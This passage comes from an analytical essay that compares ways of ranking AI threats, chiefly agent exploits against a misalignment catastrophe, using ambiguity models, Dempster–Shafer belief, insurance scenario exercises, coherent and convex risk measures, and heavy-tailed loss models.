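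In 2010, Larry Epstein used thought experiments like Ellsberg's to dispute whether the smooth ambiguity model separates ambiguity from a person's attitude toward it. *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, a reply by the model's creators, argues that his cases pose no difficulty for the model.

A supporter of expected loss can object that an analyst who can weight the experts could just average their probabilities, without needing φ. Klibanoff and colleagues answer that a 20% guess that a certain expert is best informed is much less solid than a 20% chance in a lottery, so it is reasonable to be more careful with the guess. Many people do seem to think this way. But the smooth model doesn't settle whether this justifies breaking independence, which is the same dispute as with distorted probabilities.

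### Belief and plausibility

Experts who each give a single probability may not mean the same thing by it. Lohn cites a study in which sceptics put the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 0.001 and a "concerned" group put it at 0.25. Lohn argues that some of this 250-fold gap may come from asking for a probability at all.

The alternative is to ask for two quantities from Dempster–Shafer theory. *Belief* is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and *plausibility* is one minus the strength of the evidence against it. For the partly hidden die, the belief that a star will come up is 1/6, because only one side is known to have a star. The plausibility is 4/6, because two sides are known to be blank.

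Lohn writes an expert's view as a triplet [C, N, I], for certainty of catastrophe, certainty of no catastrophe, and ignorance. The three numbers add up to 1. Belief is C, plausibility is C + I, and Lohn calculates probability as C / (C + N). Two very different triplets then give a probability of 0.25:

| Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
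| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.25 |

The first expert has enough evidence to be confident that a catastrophe is unlikely, while the second has almost no evidence either way. If both were assessing the misalignment threat, and if belief and plausibility were limits on its probability, the first expert's view would imply an expected loss of $2,500 billion. The second expert's view would imply anything from $10 billion to $9,970 billion, so the unanimity rule could not rank misalignment against exploits.

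The match between the two experts depends on Lohn's formula, which leaves ignorance out of the probability. A common alternative, which divides the ignorance equally between catastrophe and no catastrophe, would still give the first expert 0.25 but the second 0.499.

Lohn also shows that the sceptics and the concerned group could have the same belief in catastrophe, 0.0005, if the sceptics had much more evidence against it. This is mathematically possible, but a related study suggests that the groups differed in more than how much evidence they had. It reports that the concerned group was swayed by cases where a more intelligent species had driven others extinct, while the sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow. The concerned group was also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with many steps. Nobody asked either group about its ignorance, so the actual triplets are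 unknown.

Experts' beliefs are harder to combine than to describe. Lohn considers two independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the rest of each expert's view is ignorance, their combined belief in catastrophe is 0.32, because both give evidence for it and neither gives evidence against it. If they instead assign the rest to no catastrophe, the weight on agreement that catastrophe will occur is 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03, the weight on agreement that it won't is 0.68, and the weight on conflict is 0.29. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, giving a belief in catastrophe of 0.042. Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance, giving a belief of 0.03 and a plausibility of 0.32.

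The combined belief can therefore vary about tenfold depending on how the analyst fills in what the experts left out. Lohn acknowledges that different rules can produce strange and varied results, and that these quantities may be no more accurate than probabilities. Conflict among experts can also make it wrong to treat belief and plausibility as limits on a probability. The method is better for revealing what an expert means than for ranking threats, and a ranking would still need a rule for weighing belief against plausibility.

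### Estimates from scenarios

A range of probabilities helps only if analysts know which events the probabilities refer to. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Dark Speculation* (2025) that analysts of frontier AI often don't know this. A regulator who worries that a new drug will damage livers knows what liver damage looks like and needs only to estimate how often it will occur. Many AI catastrophes haven't been described that clearly, and an analyst who works from past incidents will leave them out.

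The paper proposes that an agency write a detailed story of one catastrophe, such as a terrorist using an AI system to design a nerve agent and spreading it on the New York subway. Insurance underwriters, working separately, would estimate how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost. The agency would multiply the two figures, add the result to its estimate of total risk, publish everything, and repeat the process with another story.

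In their model, an analyst who skips the exercise still has some probability π of thinking of a given catastrophe, and so on average misses a share 1 − π of its expected loss. If π were 30% for the misalignment threat, the analyst would underestimate its $10 billion expected loss by $7 billion on average.

The procedure produces an expected loss, so it still requires choosing a single probability, but it supplies figures for events that would otherwise be missing from the list. An analyst could also use the spread of the underwriters' answers as the range for a worst-case or smooth rule.

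Separating writers from underwriters is supposed to stop vivid stories from inflating the estimates. In the model this works if the underwriters become more sceptical about frequency as the story becomes more extreme. Carpenter and colleagues assume this behaviour and do not test it. The same scepticism would lower the estimate for an extreme catastrophe that was a real danger. If the underwriters share the writers' anxiety, one inflated estimate could lead a regulator to ban or delay a technology without good reason, especially in the early rounds when there are few other estimates to dilute it.

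In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) point to a working precedent. The United States created a terrorism insurance programme in 2002, and since 2016 the Treasury Department has used a yearly "data call" to ask insurers what an imagined attack would cost them. Participation has been mandatory since 2017 for all but small insurers, and at least 90% respond. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. The whole programme costs between $4 million and $7 million a year.

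They recommend a similar exercise for AI. They take seriously the objection that an AI catastrophe could be global and set off further disasters, but they reply that insurers can already estimate many of the resulting losses, since a cyberattack damages the same things whether or not AI was involved. They add that in late 2001 most people thought terrorism was uninsurable too.

These replies are much stronger for exploits than for misalignment. The data call covers the size of the loss, assuming the attack happens, so an AI version might improve the $10,000 billion figure but not the 0.1%. Even the size would be hard to estimate, since one modelled attack on nuclear power plants produced losses of more than $240 billion, about a fortieth of the misalignment catastrophe. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS,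 also points out that insurers lack the data on the frequency and severity of AI losses that all pricing requires, and that cyber insurance took roughly 20 years to mature.

### Who draws the range

Critics of these rules object that whoever draws the range also chooses the ranking:

| Range for the chance of catastrophe | Expected loss from misalignment | Order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% to 0.2% | $1 billion to $20 billion | Exploits first under every distribution |
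| 0.01% to 1% | $1 billion to $100 billion | Misalignment first if the worst case gets more than 23% of the weight |
| 0.01% to 25% | $1 billion to $2,500 billion | Misalignment first if the worst case gets more than 0.9% of the weight |
| 0.3% to 1% | $30 billion to $100 billion | Misalignment first under every distribution |

Adding one alarmed expert to a panel can move it from the first row to the third. Gilboa and colleagues accept that deciding what counts as hard evidence is subjective, and compare it to choosing a significance level for a statistical test. Someone who dislikes the extreme result can apply the worst-case rule to a smaller set than the one used for unanimity. A defender can also say that an analyst who uses 0.1% has chosen a range too, with both ends at 0.1%. This is a fair reply, but a range with a badly chosen upper end may look more careful than it is.

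The worst-case rule can also waste good evidence. If 99 experts say 0.01% and one says 1%, misalignment scores $100 billion, the same as if all of them had said 1%. Nothing the 99 learn will change the score until someone persuades the last expert or removes that view from the set. The smooth model handles this case better. With equal weights on the experts and φ squaring its input, misalignment scores about 101 and exploits score 576, so exploits rank first. Defenders of the worst-case rule would say the set should contain only views the evidence supports, but then someone has to make the difficult decision about which views those are.

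The worst-case rule can also lead an analyst to judge each threat by a different theory of the world. Suppose threat A would cost $100 billion on one theory and nothing on a rival theory, with the reverse true of threat B, while threat C would cost $60 billion on both. The rule ranks A and B above C. If a government can remove only one threat and chooses A, it might still lose $160 billion to B and C. If it removes C, it will lose $100 billion whichever theory is true. By the rule's own standard, the government should therefore remove C, the lowest-ranked threat. To avoid this contradiction, an analyst has to apply the rule to the total remaining loss and not to each threat alone.

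The unanimity rule keeps a single alarmed expert from determining the ranking and avoids mixing theories, but it often gives no ranking, and a government with a budget to spend still has to choose. Gilboa and colleagues see this as a reason to use two rankings: an incomplete one for what the evidence can justify to others, and a complete one for the decision. Knowing where the incomplete ranking stops is useful because it shows what the experts still need to agree on. In the running example, they need to agree only on whether the probability of catastrophe is above or below 0.24%.

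## Whether the coherence axioms should bind a ranking of threats

Coherent risk measures differ on whether exploits or misalignment ranks first, so requiring coherence can't determine the order. The requirement can still rule out measures that aren't coherent, but only if the axioms are appropriate for a ranking.

*On E-Backtesting* (2026) notes that the axioms have clear interpretations for financial losses on given assets. Harm from AI often isn't financial, and a ranking uses only the order of the scores. So for each axiom, an analyst has to ask whether the reason for it in finance still applies, and what the axiom implies for the order.

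### Monotonicity

Under the monotonicity axiom, a bank that always loses at least as much as another needs at least as large a reserve. Likewise, a threat that never does less harm than another should not rank below it. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, checked the four coherence axioms against AI agents and found that only monotonicity held without qualification.

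Some plausible scores fail even this test. Suppose an analyst scores each threat by its average loss plus two standard deviations. A certain loss of $100 billion scores $100 billion. A coin toss between losing $100 billion and losing nothing has an average loss of $50 billion and a standard deviation of $50 billion, so it scores $150 billion. The toss ranks higher even though it can never cost more than the certain loss.

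### Subadditivity for independent threats

Suppose two independent threats each have a 4% chance of causing a $100 billion loss. At the 95% level, each has a value at risk of zero, because it causes no loss 96% of the time. The chance that at least one strikes is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84%, so the pair has a value at risk of $100 billion.

Expected shortfall at 95% is 0.04 × 100 / 0.05 = $80 billion for each threat. For the pair, the worst 5% of cases are made up of the 0.16% in which both threats strike, with a loss of $200 billion, and another 4.84% in which only one does, with a loss of $100 billion. The average loss is (0.16 × 200 + 4.84 × 100) / 5, or $103.2 billion, well below the $160 billion total for the two threats measured separately.

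Artzner and colleagues justified the subadditivity axiom by saying that "a merger does not create extra risk". Rau-Bredow, in *Bigger Is Not Always Safer* (2019), notes that academics and regulators widely accept this but argues that bank mergers can create new risks, such as new routes for contagion. For a list of threats, the better reason for the axiom is that nobody should be able to hide a danger by dividing it into small categories.

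Castagnoli, Cattelan and colleagues (2021) point out in *Star-shaped Risk Measures* that the median of several coherent risk measures may not be coherent. If a panel's estimates are combined by taking the median, the risk of two threats together can therefore exceed the sum of their separate risks. Suppose one expert expects threat A to cost $100 billion and threat B nothing, a second expects the reverse, and a third expects neither to cost anything. The median is zero for A, zero for B and $100 billion for the two together. The mean avoids this problem, giving $33.3 billion for each threat and $66.7 billion for the pair.

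### One model that fails everywhere

Independence is a strong assumption when the same AI model runs in many places. If both 4% threats come from one flaw in a shared model, they strike together and cost $200 billion:

| Measure | Independent pair | Shared flaw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected loss | $8 billion | $8 billion |
| Value at risk, 95% | $100 billion | $0 |
| Expected shortfall, 95% | $103.2 billion | $160 billion |

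Value at risk ranks the two cases in the wrong order, and expected loss is the same for both. Expected shortfall rises to exactly the sum of the two separate scores. Subadditivity caps the pair's score at that sum, but it doesn't guarantee that combining many risks will bring the score below the sum.

Nagaraj and Lee prove a version of this for a large fleet of agents. Each agent loses M in a shared shock that has probability p, and also has independent losses that average μ. As the fleet grows, the expected shortfall of the average loss per agent approaches

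Mp / (1 − τ) + μ,

where τ is the confidence level and p is at most 1 − τ. For a $100 billion shock with a 4% chance and no other losses, that is $80 billion per agent at the 95% level, however many agents there are. If the same failures were independent, the figure would approach $4 billion. In a simulation with illustrative inputs, Nagaraj and Lee found that 256 independent agents needed $153 of capital each, while 256 agents on one model needed $782 each.

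Buying models from several companies may not restore independence. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of AI agents in financial markets, found that two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company. Nagaraj and Lee add that agents running different models can still fail together if they defer to one another more under stress.

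Hedden and Raghavan (2026) are less worried about shared models, but their arguments do little to weaken the case for scoring a shared flaw above two independent ones. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, they warn against a quick analogy with farming, where planting a single crop raises the risk of total failure. The objections to shared models that they question concern exclusion, gaming and the use of information in areas such as hiring and lending.

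Failures that happen together can also make each other worse. If the shared flaw caused $500 billion of damage because each failure hampered recovery from the other, the expected shortfall would be $400 billion, far above the $160 billion sum. Subadditivity still holds because it concerns the sum of the two original losses, and the additional $300 billion is a third loss. An analyst who scores the two threats separately will miss the additional loss.

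### Ten times the deaths

Positive homogeneity, which requires a loss ten times as large to score ten times as high, is disputed even in finance. Föllmer and Schied (2002), in *Convex measures of risk and trading constraints*, objected that multiplying a position by a large factor may create an additional liquidity risk, meaning its owner may struggle to sell it at a fair price.

Disasters have a similar problem. A catastrophe that killed 800 million people would leave nine tenths of humanity to help the survivors and rebuild. One that killed all 8 billion would cause ten times as many deaths and leave nobody to recover. If recovery matters, the second is more than ten times as bad.

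Many people don't seem to judge it that way. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) surveyed 2,507 people in Britain and the United States. The British Psychological Society's account of the study describes a comparison of three outcomes: no catastrophe, one that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Fewer than a quarter of respondents thought the step from 80% to 100% was the larger difference. The step from no catastrophe to 80% involves four times as many deaths, so the majority's answer is compatible with positive homogeneity.

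Survey answers about extinction depend on what people are asked. More people found extinction uniquely bad when Schubert and colleagues asked about an animal species instead of humans. In *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, Rheinberger and Treich (2016) reviewed studies of how people judge social risks and found more evidence against a special aversion to catastrophes than for one. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, about a quarter of American respondents called human extinction within 100 years neither good nor bad. These findings make it hard to claim that the public wants a penalty for the largest disasters, but they don't show that such a penalty would be wrong.

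An analyst can keep positive homogeneity by counting the lost future as part of the loss. Killing everyone is then far more than ten times the loss of killing a tenth of the population, and the score can rise in proportion to the loss. This requires assigning a value to the loss from extinction, and the ranking under expected loss already depends on that value. Alternatively, the analyst can measure the loss only in deaths or dollars and use a risk measure that grows faster than the loss.

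Either approach needs a severity scale on which "ten times" has a clear meaning. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) surveyed 210 benchmarks and found that only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled justification for the levels. It recommends that designers state whether their levels are equal steps, follow a power law or mark catastrophic thresholds. Without that information, nobody can tell whether level 4 is twice as bad as level 2, so neither positive homogeneity nor translation invariance has a definite meaning.

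Anyone who rejects positive homogeneity because they think ten times the loss deserves more than ten times the score must also reject subadditivity. Applying subadditivity to a loss and a copy of itself gives ρ(2L) ≤ 2ρ(L), and repeating the step gives ρ(10L) ≤ 10ρ(L), so ten times the loss can get at most ten times the score. Castagnoli and colleagues criticize subadditivity for this tendency to ignore the danger of concentration.

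### Convex measures

Föllmer and Schied replaced both axioms with a weaker one, *convexity*:

ρ(λX + (1 − λ)Y) ≤ λρ(X) + (1 − λ)ρ(Y), for any λ between 0 and 1.

A *convex measure* satisfies this condition together with monotonicity and translation invariance. Every coherent measure is convex, but a convex measure need not be coherent.

An economy can split its work between two AI models, even though nobody can hold half a threat. Suppose each model has an independent 4% chance of a flaw that would cost $100 billion if everyone used it, or $50 billion if half did. With one model, expected shortfall at 95% is $80 billion. With an even split it is $51.6 billion, so the split looks safer, as convexity requires. But value at risk at 95% rises from zero to $50 billion, which makes the split look more dangerous.

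This assumes that halving a model's use halves the damage it can do. If either model could cause the full $100 billion loss alone, adding a second model would nearly double the chance of that loss and raise expected shortfall to $100 billion. When one failure is enough to cause the full loss, convexity gives no reason to think that having more AI developers is safer.

Föllmer and Schied proved that, when there are finitely many possible outcomes, every convex measure has the form

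ρ(L) = sup (E_Q[L] − α(Q)), with Q running over all distributions,

where α(Q) is a penalty for moving to the distribution Q. For a coherent measure, the penalty is either zero or infinite, so every distribution is either fully in the worst-case set or out of it. A convex measure can also include far-fetched distributions at a discount.

Their example with an exponential loss function leads to the *entropic measure*. With a parameter θ for caution, it is

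ρ(L) = (1/θ) × log E[exp(θL)].

The penalty is 1/θ times the relative entropy of Q, a standard measure of how far Q departs from the analyst's original distribution. A larger θ reduces the penalty for any given departure and so gives more weight to large losses.

| 1/θ | Exploits | Misalignment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $10,000 billion | $24.0 billion | $17.2 billion |
| $5,000 billion | $24.0 billion | $31.8 billion |
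| $1,000 billion | $24.1 billion | $3,137 billion |

When 1/θ is $5,000 billion, the worst distribution raises the chance of a misalignment catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.73%. The expected loss is then $73.4 billion, and subtracting a penalty of $41.6 billion gives $31.8 billion. The crossover is at about $6,400 billion.

Without positive homogeneity, multiplying every loss by the same factor can change the order of threats. In the first row, exploits rank above misalignment. If every loss in both threats were ten times as large, exploits would score $241 billion and misalignment $31,366 billion. A supporter would defend this reversal because the larger catastrophe would threaten recovery, unlike the larger exploit losses.

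The entropic measure also violates subadditivity, so dividing a threat can lower its total score. Suppose an analyst divides the misalignment catastrophe into ten losses of $1,000 billion, all caused by the same event. In the first row's setting, each piece scores $1.05 billion, so the ten total $10.5 billion, compared with $17.2 billion for the whole. But the entropic score is never below the expected loss, so no division can bring the total below the expected $10 billion.

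The larger problem is fanaticism. With 1/θ at $10,000 billion, a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of losing $1 million billion scores about $539,000 billion, more than half of the full loss. Making a loss this large ten times less likely lowers the score by only about $23,000 billion. Unless the loss has a firm upper limit, an analyst who switches to the entropic measure to account for lost recovery may end up with a list of remote possibilities.

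### Adding a sure loss

Translation invariance comes directly from capital rules. In *Convex and coherent risk measures*, Föllmer and Schied motivate it by treating the score as the amount of money that would make a position acceptable to a supervisor.

Nagaraj and Lee argue that AI agents have no equivalent of capital. A leaked customer record has no agreed dollar value, and no reserve can undo an irreversible action. Controls such as human review can reduce harm, but not at a fixed rate. In their simulation, the first unit of review capacity lowered the 99% value at risk by $4,056 and the last by only $589. Even in finance, *Risk measures beyond frictionless markets* (Arduca and Munari, 2021) had to drop translation invariance once it included transaction costs and limits on trading.

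These are good reasons not to read a threat's score as a reserve, but they don't show how an additional certain harm should affect the ranking. Translation invariance implies that adding the same certain loss to two threats never changes their order. That seems reasonable if the loss will happen anyway, whether it is in dollars or deaths.

Without translation invariance, a risk measure can reverse its ranking of two threats when the same certain loss is added to both. *Quasi-Logconvex Measures of Risk* (2022) describes *return risk measures*, which satisfy monotonicity and positive homogeneity but need not satisfy translation invariance. The root mean square, √E[L²], satisfies the same two conditions for losses that can't fall below zero, and it ranks threats exactly as expected squared loss does. Its value is $26.8 billion for exploits and $316 billion for misalignment. But if a certain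 loss of more than about $3,546 billion were added to both, exploits would rank above misalignment.

Someone could defend this, since people who have already lost a great deal may judge further losses differently. But the analyst would then have to estimate all the other harm the world will suffer before ranking any two threats. Translation invariance avoids that work, so it is convenient even though the banker's reason for it no longer applies.

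### Equal losses from different causes

Most risk measures in use satisfy law invariance, although it isn't one of the four coherence axioms. A law-invariant measure ranks an attack, an accident and an irreversible failure equally if their loss distributions are the same. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) gives a practical reason for using such measures, which is that an analyst can estimate them from observed losses alone. This helps with exploits but not with misalignment, which has no record of observed losses.

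An analyst can include irreversibility in the size of the loss without giving up the condition. Nagaraj and Lee multiply the initial harm by 1 − ψ, where ψ is the chance of detecting the harm in time multiplied by the chance of then repairing it. In their simulation, ψ is 0.85 in ordinary conditions, 0.25 during an attack and zero for irreversible harm. An initial harm of $100 billion therefore counts as $15 billion in ordinary conditions, $75 billion during an attack and $100 billion if it is irreversible.

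Deliberate harm is more difficult because attackers adapt. If a government blocks one route, they may switch to another, so last year's losses may be a poor guide to next year's. Nagaraj and Lee propose setting the penalty α(Q) for an attack by the resources the attacker would need to bring about Q. For an accident, the penalty would reflect how implausible Q is. An attack and an accident with the same estimated distribution could then get different scores, which breaks law invariance. The worst-case rule breaks it too, since a 4% chance based on good data can score lower than a 4% chance based on a guess.

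Scoring each threat alone with a law-invariant measure also ignores whether its losses would coincide with others. Suppose a government already faces a 4% chance of losing $100 billion, and two new threats each have the same odds and size. One is independent of the existing danger, and the other would strike in the same event. The two threats tie when scored alone, but the independent one raises the government's total expected shortfall at 95% by $23.2 billion, while the other raises it by $80 billion. Ranking threats by how much each adds to the total solves this problem, and a law-invariant measure can do that.

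### What each measure gives up

A ranking needs monotonicity and some protection against hiding a danger by splitting it into smaller threats. Scoring every threat at or above its expected loss gives that protection without full subadditivity, because the scores of the pieces then can't add up to less than the expected loss of the whole. Value at risk fails this weaker requirement because it scores misalignment at zero. Only a capital rule needs the score to rise by a dollar for each dollar of certain loss.

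The remaining conditions conflict with giving extra weight to catastrophes. If a ranking satisfies the independence condition of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, it orders threats by the expected value of some badness function. A standard result is that adding the same certain loss to two threats always preserves their order only if badness is linear or exponential in the loss. Multiplying every loss by the same factor always preserves the order only if badness is a power of the loss. Only a linear function meets both conditions, and it ranks threats by expected loss.

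| Measure | Conditions it violates | First in the running example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected loss | None | Exploits |
| Value at risk, 99% | Subadditivity, independence | Exploits |
| Expected shortfall, 97.5% | Independence | Misalignment |
| Square-root distortion | Independence | Misalignment |
| Entropic measure | Positive homogeneity, subadditivity | Misalignment, if 1/θ is below about $6,400 billion |
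| Root mean square | Translation invariance | Misalignment |
| Worst case over 0.01% to 1% | Law invariance, independence | Misalignment |

An analyst who thinks catastrophes deserve more weight than their expected loss gives them therefore has to choose which condition to reject. Positive homogeneity is the easiest to reject if the largest losses make recovery impossible and the analyst hasn't already included that in the loss estimates. An analyst who has included it can keep positive homogeneity, but then has to reject independence or translation invariance to justify any further weight on the tail.

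## What heavy tails do to each measure

In the running example, exploits never cost more than $60 billion and misalignment never costs more than $10,000 billion. Real threats have no such clear limits. If losses become rarer only slowly as they get larger, some risk measures give infinite scores, and they can't rank two threats that both score infinity.

### The tail index

The standard model of a heavy tail is the *Pareto distribution*. If m is the smallest possible loss, the probability of exceedance is

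P(L > x) = (m/x)ᵃ, for x of at least m,

where a is the *tail index*. At an index of 2, a loss ten times as large is a hundred times less likely. At an index of 1, it is only ten times less likely. A lower index therefore means a heavier tail.

Expected loss is the area under this curve. The area from 0 to m is m, and the area beyond m is m/(a − 1) if a is greater than 1, so the expected loss is am/(a − 1). If a is 1 or less, the area beyond m is infinite, and so is the expected loss.

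Value at risk at level p is m(1 − p)^(−1/a), which is finite for any tail index a. Expected shortfall is the average of these quantiles from p up to 1. It equals a/(a − 1) times the value at risk if a exceeds 1, and is infinite otherwise. Raising p doesn't make it finite, because that removes only the smaller losses from the average.

The power distortion raises each exceedance probability to the power r, which turns (m/x)ᵃ into (m/x)ᵃʳ, the curve of a Pareto distribution with index ar. The score is therefore finite only if ar exceeds 1. A smaller r puts more weight on the tail, so it requires a lighter tail (a larger a) to keep the score finite. For example, the square root (r = 0.5) requires a to be above 2.

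Suppose the chance of a misalignment catastrophe is still 0.1%, but the cost of the catastrophe follows a Pareto distribution that starts at $5,000 billion. With a tail index of 2, the average cost is $10,000 billion, as before.

| Tail index | Expected loss | Expected shortfall, 97.5% | Power distortion, r = 0.9 | Square root |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | $7.5 billion | $300 billion | $15.8 billion | $474 billion |
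| 2 | $10 billion | $400 billion | $22.4 billion | Infinite |
| 1.5 | $15 billion | $600 billion | $38.5 billion | Infinite |
| 1.2 | $30 billion | $1,200 billion | $135 billion | Infinite |
| 1.1 | $55 billion | $2,200 billion | Infinite | Infinite |
| 1 | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite |

If the expected loss from exploits stays at $24 billion, misalignment ranks above exploits once its tail index falls below about 1.26. Under the power distortion with r = 0.9, the threshold is about 1.85.

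The Wang transform requires only a tail index above 1 to give a finite value, because it raises very small probabilities by less than any power function does. Expected squared loss is finite only if the index is above 2. The entropic measure is infinite for every Pareto tail, because exp(θL) grows faster than any power of the loss L.

Chen and Wang (2024) point out in *Infinite-mean models in risk management* that convex risk measures are infinite, and so not useful, when the expected loss is infinite. Value at risk remains usable, as does *range value at risk*, which averages the quantiles between two levels and ignores everything above the higher one. But a range from 97.5% to 99.9% would give misalignment a score of zero, because the whole catastrophe lies above the 99.9% level.

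Chen and Wang also suggest comparing two losses with infinite expected values by subtracting the quantiles of one from those of the other and adding up the differences. This can rank the two losses when expected loss gives only a tie.

### What the loss data show

Analysts often estimate a tail index with the Hill method. They take the largest losses in a sample, often the top 1% to 5%, and divide each by the smallest loss in that group. The estimate is 1 divided by the average logarithm of these ratios.

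Chen and Wang collected published estimates from many fields. Two studies of cyber losses, from 2019 and 2020, put the tail index between 0.6 and 0.7. Nuclear accidents have about the same index, and earthquake losses range from 0.6 to 1.5. A study of operational losses in eight bank business lines found an index below 1 in six of them, though only two were significantly below 1.

If exploits of AI agents resemble other cyber losses, the threat that looked frequent and bounded has an infinite expected loss. The total loss from many independent incidents also has an infinite expectation, because it has the same tail index as the loss from a single incident. But the cyber studies predate today's AI agents, and applying their index to losses of hundreds of billions of dollars is a long extrapolation.

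The evidence on the total is better. Anterola and colleagues cite a 2026 estimate by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti that cybercrime does about $500 billion of damage a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Lukosiute and colleagues surveyed 27 earlier estimates and combined a British survey of businesses, an American survey of individuals, and global spending on cybersecurity. Their figure includes the cost of defence but leaves out stolen intellectual property and damage to reputations.

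Losses reported to the FBI are much smaller, at $16.6 billion from 859,532 complaints in 2024. Anterola and colleagues treat that figure as a lower bound. Over five years, the central estimate for all cybercrime is $2,500 billion, and the exploit threat in the running example is about 1% of that. That share isn't absurd, but no study supports it. The interval describes uncertainty about the yearly total and gives little information about the chance of one enormous attack.

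There is no comparable public record of dollar losses for AI agents. Accounts of the attack on Cline, for example, give the number of systems it reached but not what it cost. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers build a shared database of AI incidents, combining public reports with private data from policyholders.

Nobody has observed a catastrophic misalignment event, so there are no loss data to apply the Hill method to, and any tail index for such events is an assumption.

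Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, presents a theoretical model of an AI system that is stable until some quantity, such as computing power or the strength of an attack, passes a critical value. The system then jumps to a new state and causes a large loss. Perrier concludes that under certain conditions the losses have a Pareto-like tail.

The heavy tail comes mostly from those conditions. If the loss grows as a power of the distance past the threshold, the loss has a Pareto tail only when the distance does. The model shows how a heavy tail could arise, but it gives no reason to choose a tail index of 0.7 over 3.

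### The dismal theorem

A lack of data can itself produce a heavy tail. The economist Martin Weitzman argued this about climate change in 2009 and called the result the dismal theorem.

Suppose the logarithm of a loss follows a normal distribution, which has a thin tail, but an analyst has to estimate its mean and spread from n observations. A finite sample cannot rule out a very wide spread. If the analyst starts with no firm view and averages over all possible means and spreads, weighted by how well they fit the data, the resulting distribution for the logarithm of the loss is a Student t with n − 1 degrees of freedom.

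If the analyst has to estimate the spread from n observations, the chance that the logarithm of the loss exceeds y falls roughly like 1/yⁿ⁻¹. The chance that the loss itself exceeds x then falls like 1/(log x)ⁿ⁻¹, which is slower than any Pareto tail. The expected loss is therefore infinite however many observations the analyst has, although it would be finite if the analyst knew the spread.

Weitzman's theorem assumes that the harm from losing a little more consumption grows without limit as people approach having nothing. If the tail is also heavy enough, society should be willing to give up an unlimited amount today to secure slightly more consumption in the future.

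William Nordhaus replied in 2011 that the theorem holds only if the tail is very heavy and the harm from losing consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. If either condition fails, ordinary cost–benefit analysis can give a finite answer.

This is a good reply to the claim that such analysis is impossible, but it helps less with ranking threats, because a finite answer can still depend heavily on the point where harm stops rising, which nobody has observed.

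### Losses in a finite world

A simpler objection is that no loss can be infinite, because there is only so much money to lose and only so many people who can die.

Chen and Wang accept that real losses have limits but still defend infinite-mean models, because these models often fit the data better. If losses follow a Pareto distribution with an index of 0.65, the sample average typically grows about 3.5-fold each time the sample becomes ten times larger. An upper limit would eventually stop this growth, but an analyst might never have enough data to see it stop. Chen and Wang warn that putting a bound on such a model can give varying or even misleading results.

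Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, propose a method for losses that have a limit but look as if they don't. Let b be the smallest loss and H the largest. The method converts each loss Y into

Z = b − H × log((H − Y)/(H − b)).

For losses far below the limit, Z is almost the same as Y. As Y approaches H, Z goes to infinity. The analyst fits an ordinary heavy tail to Z, then converts the fitted distribution back to Y and calculates its average. Taleb and Cirillo call this the *shadow mean*, because it isn't immediately visible in the data. If the fitted tail is exactly Pareto and c stands for b/H, the shadow mean is

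b + (H − b) × eᶜ × cᵃ × Γ(1 − a, c),

where Γ is the upper incomplete gamma function. This is finite even when the index is below 1, but it depends on H. When H is much larger than b and the index is below 1, the shadow mean grows roughly in proportion to H¹⁻ᵃ. At an index of 0.65, a limit ten times higher makes it a little more than twice as large.

To apply this to the exploit threat, suppose exploits still cost $20 billion in 90% of five-year periods. In the other 10%, they now cost at least $60 billion rather than exactly $60 billion, and these losses have a tail index of 0.65.

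| Highest possible exploit loss | Expected loss | Expected shortfall, 97.5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $60 billion (running example) | $24 billion | $60 billion |
| $1,000 billion | $48 billion | $752 billion |
| $10,000 billion | $98 billion | $2,730 billion |
| $100,000 billion | $212 billion | $7,260 billion |

The original misalignment threat has an expected loss of $10 billion and an expected shortfall of $400 billion. Exploits now rank above it on both measures, even when their losses are capped at $1,000 billion. Misalignment ranked higher on expected shortfall in the running example only because exploits couldn't cost more than $60 billion.

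Giving misalignment a heavy tail as well can change the order again. If its losses start at $5,000 billion and have the same index of 0.65, its expected loss is $27 billion with a limit of $100,000 billion, and $159 billion with a limit of $8 million billion, the cost of extinction at $1 million per person. Misalignment would then rank above exploits if exploits could cost at most $1,000 billion, but below them if exploits could cost up to $100,000 billion.

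How an analyst imposes the limit also affects the expected loss, though less than the limit itself does. With a limit of $10,000 billion, the smooth conversion gives exploits an expected loss of $98 billion. Cutting off the tail at the limit and rescaling the rest gives $76 billion. Treating every larger loss as exactly $10,000 billion gives $110 billion. Taleb and Cirillo prefer the smooth version because it avoids an abrupt break in the distribution.

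Proposed natural limits on losses include a company's market value for its own losses and the world's population for deaths in war. For misalignment, the limit could be 8 billion deaths or all the future lives that extinction would prevent. We can't tell from data which limit is right, because a tail with a distant limit looks almost the same as one without a limit until losses come close to that limit.

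### When sharing a risk makes it worse

Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022) proved in *An unexpected stochastic dominance* that sharing independent Pareto losses with an index of 1 or less increases the risk, although people usually expect sharing to reduce it.

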